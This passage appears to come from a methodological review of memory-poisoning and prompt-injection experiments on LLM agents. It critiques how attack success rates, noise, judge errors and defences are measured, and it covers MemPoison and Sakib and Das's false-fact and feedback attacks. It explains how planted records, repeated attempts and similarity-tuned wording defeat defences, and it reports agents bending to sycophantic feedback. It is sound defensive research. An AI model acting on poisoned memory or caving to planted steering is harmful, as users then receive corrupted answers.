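| GPT-4o mini | 1 (1.72%) | 1 (0.91%) | 3 (3.06%) | 5 (1.9%) |
| Gemma2-9B | 5 (8.62%) | 5 (4.55%) | 10 (10.20%) | 20 (7.5%) |
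| Phi3-14B | 20 (34.48%) | 19 (17.27%) | 18 (18.37%) | 57 (21.4%) |

These counts add up to 83 changed answers, but the paper's text gives 82. The text is probably wrong, since 83 out of 1,064 is 7.80% and 82 would be 7.71%.

Phi3-14B accounts for 57 of the 83 changes. Without it, the overall rate falls from 7.80% to 3.3%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of models.

Sakib and Das also suggest that several models are more vulnerable in networking and cybersecurity than in machine learning. Across all four models, the rate is 11.2% in cybersecurity, 7.9% in networking and 5.9% in machine learning. But Phi3-14B made 20 of the 26 changes in cybersecurity. Without it, the rates are 3.4%, 4.4% and 2.1%, based on 6, 13 and 7 changed answers. Differences this small could come from a few hard questions.

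### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Sakib and Das report no repeated clean run, so their answer-change rates include an unknown amount of repeat-run noise. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4 mini, which changed only one of 266 answers. Since noise adds changes, neither noise nor the false facts could have had much effect. The upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its change rate is about 2.1%.

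The missing run matters a great deal for Phi3-14B. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically answered only 50–80% of questions consistently at low temperatures, while three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters reached 96–99% at their best settings.

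One of the small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 79% of general-knowledge questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3 and 50% at 1.0. When a question has no consistent answer, at least 36% of the possible pairs among the ten runs give different answers. At least 7% of this model's answers would therefore differ between two runs at the lower temperature, and at least 18% at the higher one. Its accuracy, however, varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point from run to run.

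The law school test that Ku used is an even closer parallel. Two small models answered 57% and 63% of 1,037 questions correctly, close to Phi3-14B's 60% in cybersecurity. After Ku shuffled the answer options, one model lost 150 correct answers and gained 158, and the other lost 130 and gained 129. So 25–30% of their answers changed between right and wrong without any attack.

Phi3-14B's change rates of 17–34% are in a similar range. The two experiments show that a model of modest accuracy can change this many answers for harmless reasons. They don't show how noisy Phi3-14B's answers were for Sakib and Das, because neither experiment tested that model and Ku's changes include the effect of the new option order.

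Sakib and Das conclude that false facts affected the open models more than the GPT models. On the same 266 questions, Phi3-14B changed 57 answers, while GPT-5.4 mini changed one. Greater sensitivity to memory could explain this difference, but so could weaker knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the answers changes them more easily under any disturbance.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) moved the options of each question through every position for 41 open models on 12 sets of questions. More accurate models tended to change their choice on a smaller share of questions, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and that share. Changes were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. The order of the four models in the false-fact table may therefore partly reflect how well they knew the material.

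The same explanation limits what GPT-5.4 mini's good result means. In *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, at its highest reasoning setting. A quiz on networking basics probably contains few questions on which such a model is uncertain. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba in which the effect of option order on four models was detectable only at accuracies of roughly 60–95%; above that range, a ceiling effect hid it. GPT-5.4 mini might still be misled by false facts on harder questions.

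The contents of the memory could matter too. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* found that correct starting records greatly reduced attack success, but Sakib and Das don't report how many correct records the memory held.

### The missing accuracy figures

According to the abstract, the experiment measures changes in answer accuracy, but the paper contains no table of accuracy after the manipulation. The answer-change rate can't replace that table, because a changed answer may be a correction or a new error. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) makes the same criticism of research on how models respond to disagreement, where a single rate of changed answers combines cases where the model corrects a mistake with cases where it gives in.

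The missing accuracy drops can be no larger than the published answer-change rates, because a right answer cannot become wrong without changing. GPT-5.4 mini therefore lost at most 0.91 points of accuracy in machine learning and none in the other two topics. GPT-4o mini lost at most 3.06 points in any topic.

The limits for Phi3-14B are too wide to be useful. Its 20 changed answers in cybersecurity could mean that accuracy fell by 34 points or stayed the same.

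### How far the five examples moved answers to C

This table gives the number of times the agent chose C, with the steering gain in percentage points in brackets:

| Topic and model | Clean run | After five examples | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: GPT-5.4 mini | 12 | 12 (0) | 13 (+1.7) |
| Cybersecurity: GPT-4o mini | 12 | 12 (0) | 13 (+1.7) |
| Cybersecurity: Gemma2-9B | 10 | 10 (0) | 15 (+8.6) |
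| Cybersecurity: Phi3-14B | 8 | 13 (+8.6) | 15 (+12.1) |
| Machine learning: GPT-5.4 mini | 13 | 14 (+0.9) | 14 (+0.9) |
| Machine learning: GPT-4o mini | 12 | 14 (+1.8) | 16 (+3.6) |
| Machine learning: Gemma2-9B | 13 | 14 (+0.9) | 18 (+4.5) |
| Machine learning: Phi3-14B | 10 | 13 (+2.7) | 20 (+9.1) |
| Networking: GPT-5.4 mini | 13 | 14 (+1.0) | 14 (+1.0) |
| Networking: GPT-4o mini | 13 | 14 (+1.0) | 15 (+2.0) |
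| Networking: Gemma2-9B | 12 | 14 (+2.0) | 23 (+11.2) |
| Networking: Phi3-14B | 13 | 16 (+3.1) | 18 (+5.1) |

The largest gain from the examples, 8.62 points for Phi3-14B in cybersecurity, is a net gain of five answers. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed to C and how many changed from C to another option. In the most favourable case, where none changed from C, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.06. If six changed to C and one changed from it, p rises to 0.13. All the other gains from the examples are three answers or fewer.

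The table as a whole is slightly more persuasive than any single row. The models chose C more often in nine of the twelve combinations and less often in none. Phi3-14B chose it 11 more times over the three topics, which would be significant if no more than seven answers had switched away from C. This is weak evidence because it pools the topics after the results are known, but the examples may well have had a small effect on Phi3-14B.

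For the other models, the examples may even have improved accuracy. In machine learning, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemma2-9B chose C 13, 12 and 13 times in the clean run, and 14 times each after the examples. In networking, they chose it 13, 13 and 12 times in the clean run, and again 14 times each afterwards. One explanation is that C was the correct answer to 14 questions in each topic, and the examples led the models to choose it on the one or two they had missed. Measuring the steering gain only on questions where C is wrong would show whether this happened.

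Sakib and Das promoted only C, so their results don't show whether another letter would have been easier to promote. According to *SCOPE* (2025), GPT-4o mini tends to favour the first option. Examples with A as the answer might therefore have changed its answers more than examples with C, or less if it already chose A too often.

### Feedback had a clearer effect, but not through memory

The gains from feedback are larger. Gemma2-9B chose C 11 more times in networking, and Phi3-14B chose it 10 more times in machine learning. If no answers switched from C to another option, the p-values are about 0.001 and 0.002. Both remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 24 comparisons in the table, though the second only barely does. Without that correction, the p-value would stay below 0.05 with up to seven answers switching away from C for the gain of 11, and up to five for the gain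 of 10.

The largest gain in percentage points, Phi3-14B's 12.07 in cybersecurity, is less certain. It amounts to only seven answers out of 58, which gives p = 0.016 at best and is not significant after the correction.

Many of the new choices were probably wrong. If C was correct on about 14 networking questions, as the GPT models' answers suggest, then at least 9 of Gemma2-9B's 23 choices of C were mistakes.

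However, the feedback was in the prompt, not in the agent's memory. The agent read it right after answering, while the question was still in its context. The experiment therefore tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user says, rather than memory manipulation.

Letting the agent answer again may also have raised C's share by itself. If the agent retried only when its first answer was not C, as the word "retry" suggests, its answers could change to C but not away from it. Switches to C that happened only because the agent's answers were unstable would then have been counted as steering.

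Jittham (2026) included a control for this in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, where six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. A neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of their answers, while contradicting them changed 15–34%. If a neutral retry in the quiz also changed 4–11% of the answers other than C, and a third of the changed answers became C, then C's share would rise by about 1 to 3 points without any feedback favouring it. That could explain nearly all the gains of the two GPT models, but not gains of 9 to 12 points.

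Huang and Zhang use a stricter control. They replay a conversation up to the model's first answer and ask for the answer again, once with the user's objection and once with only that line deleted. Across eleven commercial models, the wording of the objection strongly affected which models changed their answers. When a user stated the opposite opinion on a moral question fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini reversed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 13.1 points more often. When the user expressed only mild doubt, the figures were 4.7 points for GPT-5 mini and 21.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

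Whether the feedback names an answer is especially important. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, for short factual answers, the named answer accounts for almost all of the feedback's effect. Challenges that named no answer made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied three small models, including the Gemma2-9B that Sakib and Das used. They found that statements naming an answer and expressions of doubt without one acted largely through different attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The four models may therefore rank differently under different kinds of feedback.

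### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported result is that GPT-5.4 mini kept almost all its answers when its memory contained these false facts. Noise could not plausibly overturn this result, but it applies only to this quiz and these notes. It is also fairly safe to conclude that the feedback procedure moved Gemma2-9B and Phi3-14B towards C, and did so more than the five examples did.

The paper's broader claim, that simple memory manipulations noticeably affect an agent's answers, is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. Its main support is Phi3-14B's 57 changed answers, an unknown number of which are noise. The results also don't show that accuracy fell, that the examples affected the other three models, or that feedback would still work once stored in memory.

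Most of these gaps would be cheap to close. Running all four models once on every question takes 1,064 answers, each of them a choice among a few options:

| Open question | Addition | Extra answers |
|---|---|---|
| Did accuracy fall, and did any answers move away from C? | Publish the option chosen for each question in every run | None |
| How many changes were noise? | Repeat the clean run | 1,064 |
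| Would any added text have had the same effect? | Replace the false facts with harmless notes on the same topics | 1,064 |
| Does the result hold for other letters? | Use examples answered A, B and D | 3,192 |
| Does a second attempt alone favour C? | Ask for a new answer in neutral words, under the same retry rule | Up to 1,064 |
| Does the feedback work through memory? | Save it, start a new session and ask the questions there | 1,064 |

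Repeating the clean run would help most in determining whether the false facts changed the models' answers. If Phi3-14B changed only 10 of its 266 answers in that run, the false facts probably caused most of its 57 changes. If it changed 50, the main evidence for an effect would be Gemma2-9B's 20 changes, which need the same check.

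## When can scores from different tests be compared?

Sakib and Das report an attack success rate of 7.80% for false facts, and Dong and colleagues report 76.8% for MINJA. These rates count different events, so they don't show that MINJA is ten times as effective.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when attack success rates (ASRs) from different tests can be compared. Its examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests, but the argument applies to any ASR. An observed ASR estimates an underlying probability. The probabilities behind two ASRs must be worth comparing, a condition called conceptual coherence. For example, if one medical trial reports survival after two years and another reports survival after three, adding more patients would not make the comparison fair. Each test must also measure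 its own probability accurately, a condition called measurement validity.

### One attempt or many

In one published comparison, a jailbreaking method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival called GCG on 31%. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 model settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG got a single response. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

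1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1% and K = 392, this is about 98%. An attack that almost always fails can therefore look almost unstoppable.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and collecting 50 responses to each at a very high randomness setting. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although a different judge assessed success.

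The formula cannot convert a published average success rate for one attempt into a rate for many attempts, because some cases are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success on every case against one agent, while against another it always works on a fifth of the cases and never on the rest. Both agents have a single-attempt rate of 20%. After ten attempts per case, the rate is 89% for the first agent and still 20% for the second.

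Real results also differ from the formula. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have reached about 99% after 25.

Memory tests can give an attacker extra attempts that are easy to overlook. The attacker may reword a note until the agent saves it, and each later session gives the saved note another chance to take effect. In *MemoryDojo*'s test of A-Mem, the manipulation affected 21% of later tasks and at least one task in 46% of sequences. If the tasks had been independent, about 83% of average-length sequences would have been affected.

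A report should give the rate for a single attempt and, if the attacker could try again, the rate after a stated number of attempts. The clean run needs the same number of attempts. An agent that makes the unwanted choice by chance 1% of the time has about a 98% probability of making it at least once in 392 clean attempts.

### What an imperfect judge does to the rate

When replies are free text, a language model often judges whether the attack succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate it reports is, on average:

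measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes recognised (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
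| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |
| True ASR | 50% | 50% |

Solving the equation for α gives the correction:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected success rate is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 for system B. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the interval around each rate about two-thirds wider, even if the error rates are known exactly. In practice, the error rates are estimated from a sample that people have checked, which adds more uncertainty. If that sample contains only 50 real successes, a true positive rate of 76% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

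False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 2% of attacks succeed, a judge with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% will mark 6.8% as successful, and about 72% of those will be false positives.

If the judge makes errors at the same rates in the clean and manipulated runs, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR (the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate), so the effect shrinks but keeps its direction. If the error rates differ between runs, the judge can show an effect where there is none. Different error rates are likely in memory experiments because memory changes what replies look like, and the judge that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used had this problem. Experimenters should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each agent and each run.

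The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The test had only 29 questions, and the answers were chosen to be close in quality, so verdicts should be more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

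A test whose cases don't represent the threat gives misleading scores, even if the judge labels every response correctly. One jailbreak study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests and found only one where complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules. A memory test has the same problem if its planted "false preference" is something the user might really want.

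### One benchmark, ten models

The benchmark *MemPoison* gives ten models the same 1,227 cases. Human reviewers checked 2,575 candidate cases and discarded 1,007 outright, many because the planted text was too obvious or unrealistic. An attack succeeds if the reply matches the attacker's target behaviour. *MemPoison* reports successful attacks as a share of all manipulated test requests and calls this rate behavioural corruption.

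| Planted content | Cases | Average corruption |
|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful record | 353 | 45.4% |
| Several plausible records that are harmful only together | 253 | 51.7% |
| A record that takes effect only in a certain situation | 621 | 76.7% |
| All cases | 1,227 | 62.6% |

Half of the cases belong to the most successful of the three types. If the types counted equally, average corruption would be 57.9%, so a benchmark with a different mix of cases could produce a different total for identical agents.

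Clean accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 97.1%, and corruption from 54.7% to 66.9%. GPT-5 had the highest value on both measures, so high clean accuracy did not protect against corruption. The 12-point gap in corruption between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the least corrupted model, is large compared with the variation between repeated runs. Most of the other models are too close together to rank.

The paper doesn't report how often agents chose the attacker's target in clean runs, but the rate can be inferred from the other replies. Correct, ambiguous and unclear replies make up 99.96% of the clean-run total on average, so the agents almost never did what the attacker wanted without manipulation. Nearly all the measured corruption is therefore an increase over the clean run.

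A program scored the replies by comparing their words with the correct and the planted behaviour. Two people checked 800 of its labels. The program hardly ever confused clean replies with corrupted ones, but it often labelled ambiguous replies as corrupted. Of the replies it marked as corrupted, the two people gave the same label to 265, and they judged 193 of those (73%) to be corrupted. The researchers chose the sample to cover all kinds of reply, so the 73% can't be applied directly to the benchmark, but the true corruption rate is probably lower than reported.

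### What must match before two agents can be ranked

The *MemPoison* researchers also ran the benchmark with the memory system Mem0. They varied the number of stored records and compared two search methods, one based on meaning alone and a hybrid that also matches keywords. These overall corruption rates are recalculated from the published rates for each type of case:

| Stored records | GPT-5, hybrid | Qwen3-32B, hybrid | GPT-5, meaning only | Qwen3-32B, meaning only |
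|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.8% | 63.4% | 39.4% | 37.8% |
| 200 | 54.7% | 51.7% | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| 500 | 43.1% | 38.6% | 21.4% | 20.7% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B never differ by more than five points when tested in the same set-up, whereas changing the search method changes corruption by 18 to 28 points. If one lab tested GPT-5 with 500 records and the meaning-only search, and another tested Qwen3-32B with 50 records and the hybrid search, GPT-5 would seem three times as robust, even though it was slightly more vulnerable in every matched comparison.

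Two agents can be ranked only if these conditions match:

- **Attacker access.** Direct insertion skips the write step.
- **Number of planted records.** The share of the store can mislead. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted three short false conversations for each of 120 questions, only 1.2% of the stored text. The agent read 15 records per question, and planted ones made up 20% of them, or three of the 15. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.
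- **Starting memory.** Its size matters, as the Mem0 results show, and so do correct records on the same subject, which Sunil and colleagues found could displace planted ones.
- **Retrieval settings.** These include the search method and the number of records retrieved. Attacks that need several records at once benefit most when the agent retrieves more.
- **Task relevance.** The share of tasks related to the planted text should be the same for both agents.
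- **Attack effort.** The attacker should have the same number of attempts and revisions, and the same information, against each agent.

Whether to use the same retrieval settings depends on what the experimenter is comparing. Two models should have the same memory system. For two finished products, it makes more sense to keep each product's own memory and settings, since these are part of what the customer gets, and to match only the attack, the user's history and the tasks.

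### How hard did the attacker try?

Karunanidhi's experiment shows how much a result can depend on the strength of the attack. It tested a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company, which ranks records by a weighted sum that includes their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. A record from an untrusted source starts with a disadvantage, but it can still rank above a trusted one if its lead in similarity is larger than:

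trust weight × difference in trust / similarity weight

With the product's default weights, this threshold was 0.15 × 0.7/0.60 = 0.175. The planted conversations reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32. The defence therefore had no measurable effect (accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it). The same defence might have looked very effective against planted text with a lead of 0.1.

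A fixed attack gives only a lower bound on an agent's vulnerability, because an attacker can use the tested text or a more effective one. The bound is approximate, since noise and a judge's false positives can push the measured rate above the true one. Karunanidhi wrote the false statements in one pass, without trying alternatives, and so describes the results as a lower bound.

Using the same attack on every agent can also rank them wrongly. In *MemoryDojo*, when Yang and colleagues revised their planted text for each memory system, Letta went from the third most affected of five systems to the most affected. Similarly, an attack tuned on one agent and reused on another makes the second agent look more robust by comparison. A fairer test gives the attacker the same budget against each agent, tunes the attack on practice cases and measures success on new ones.

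However, an attack tuned without limit may not resemble anything real users face. Few attackers can observe an agent's memory or try thousands of wordings, and the companies that Microsoft caught promoting themselves used ordinary prefilled prompts. If enough tuning breaks every agent, the test also can't distinguish between them. These objections matter most when estimating everyday risk and least for agents that handle money or secrets, where a single determined attacker may be the main concern.

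Simple and tuned attacks are both useful tests if researchers report which one they used. A simple attack, modelled on known cases, estimates resistance to common attempts. A tuned attack with a stated budget shows how quickly that resistance fails as effort increases. Results after one, ten and 100 revisions of the attack would be more informative than either test alone. The probability that a given user will suffer an attack also depends on how often attackers try, so none of these rates measures it.

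### How to score a defence

A defence that stores nothing will stop almost every memory attack. The *MemPoison* researchers included such a control, RejectAll, which blocks every new record. Corruption was only 3.7%, but when a task depended on a legitimate update, accuracy was 2.2%. Judged by attack success alone, RejectAll would beat every practical defence in the benchmark:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Corruption |
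|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% |
| Give records from less trusted sources a lower rank | 94.0% | 52.4% |
| Reject records that look unusual | 94.0% | 43.4% |
| Screen records with a prompt-injection detector | 93.3% | 27.7% |
| Reject records that conflict with existing memory | 93.7% | 20.1% |
| Ask a language model whether to store each record | 93.8% | 17.8% |
| Combine source ranking with the unusual-record and conflict filters | 93.8% | 10.7% |
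| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | 61.3% | 58.6% |

The combined defence lowers clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, but its filters let the original clean records into memory unchecked, so this figure doesn't measure how often they would reject a legitimate update. For defences with an adjustable threshold, the researchers aimed to keep 85% of clean records and accepted losing the rest. They also fixed the attack cases in advance, so 10.7% is a lower bound on what an attacker who knew the defence could achieve. Corruption under this defence was 3.9% for openly harmful records but 14.2% for those that take effect only in a certain situation.

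Karunanidhi found a much larger hidden drawback. Raising the weight on trusted sources increased accuracy under attack from 30.0% to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the attack and labelled the records containing the correct answers as untrusted, as they might be if they came from a website. Accuracy was 85.8% without the defence and 4.2% with it, because the defended agent retrieved the correct evidence for none of the 120 questions. It mostly answered that it didn't know, which is safer than a confident false answer but still leaves the memory useless.

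A defence can also withhold relevant memories without measurably lowering accuracy. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four simple defences on ordinary conversations with no attack, using 255 questions and three runs per condition. One defence asked a language model whether each retrieved memory could be trusted. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only two had content that justified withholding them, and 26 were relevant to the question. Yet accuracy changed by +0.6 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +3.8, because the agent could usually answer without the missing memory.

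Bhowmik's study also shows how unmatched comparisons can mislead. An earlier version reported that this defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the defended and undefended agents had used different models. When Bhowmik ran the defended agent's model without any defence, the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. Even with the same model, two defences that never blocked anything appeared to improve accuracy on one conversation by 6 and 9 points, because the agent had rebuilt its memory.

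An attacker may want the defence to refuse harmless requests. *Membrane* (2026) tests an agent that remembers which past requests were unsafe. When attackers supplied up to 20% false feedback, the attack success rate for harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. With feedback that labelled safe requests as unsafe, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attack success rate that covers only harmful requests would miss most of this damage.

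A fair score for a defence needs at least four runs of the same agent: clean and manipulated memory, each with and without the defence. Karunanidhi summarises the benefit as utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy without the defence. It rose from 35% to 56% with the heavier trust weight. To measure the defence's harm, the experimenter should also add legitimate updates, including some from sources the defence distrusts, and count how many the defence blocks. Extra computing matters too, although Bhowmik found that all four defences together added only 4.5% to the tokens the agent processed.

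### What model developers report

System cards, the reports developers publish on a large model's abilities and safety tests, include robustness figures, but a prompt-injection figure does not measure robustness to memory manipulation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives prompt-injection rates from an August 2026 update. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from an automated attacker. Indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's test environments.

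These rates can't be ranked against Anthropic's 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, because the attacks and the environments differed. The environment can make a large difference. In a restricted coding task, Anthropic measured a rate of 0% for the same model over 200 attempts.

A low attack success rate for prompt injection does not imply a low rate for memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. To report on memory, a developer would need a separate test that carries over into a new session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, in a September 2026 revision to its alignment section, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same applies to a memory test with no successful attacks.

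### The minimum a published result should state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and often leave the calculation out of the published code. The table lists what readers need to interpret a memory manipulation result. The examples are from an invented test based on the 200-question quiz.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, memory system and instructions; three records retrieved per question |
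| Starting memory | 500 harmless records, including correct ones on the test topics |
| Attack | One false note per question, planted through ordinary conversation |
| Effort | One wording per note, no revisions, one attempt per question |
| Test questions | 200, each related to its note, with shuffled options |
| Storage and retrieval | 180 notes saved, 60 retrieved |
| Success event and denominator | The agent newly chose the planted option on 24 of 200 questions |
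| Planted option's share | 10 choices in the clean run, 9 in the repeated clean run, 11 in the placebo run and 32 in the manipulated run |
| Accuracy | 160 right answers in the clean run and 142 in the manipulated run; 26 lost, 8 gained |
| Uncertainty | A drop of 9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 14.6 |
| Scoring | A program compared the chosen options; for a judge, its error rates in each run |
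| Defence, if any | Clean accuracy with and without it, and the number of legitimate records it blocked |

Researchers should also publish the agent's answer to every question in every run. Others can then recalculate the score with a different definition of attack success or a different denominator, which is often the only way to compare it with one from an earlier test.
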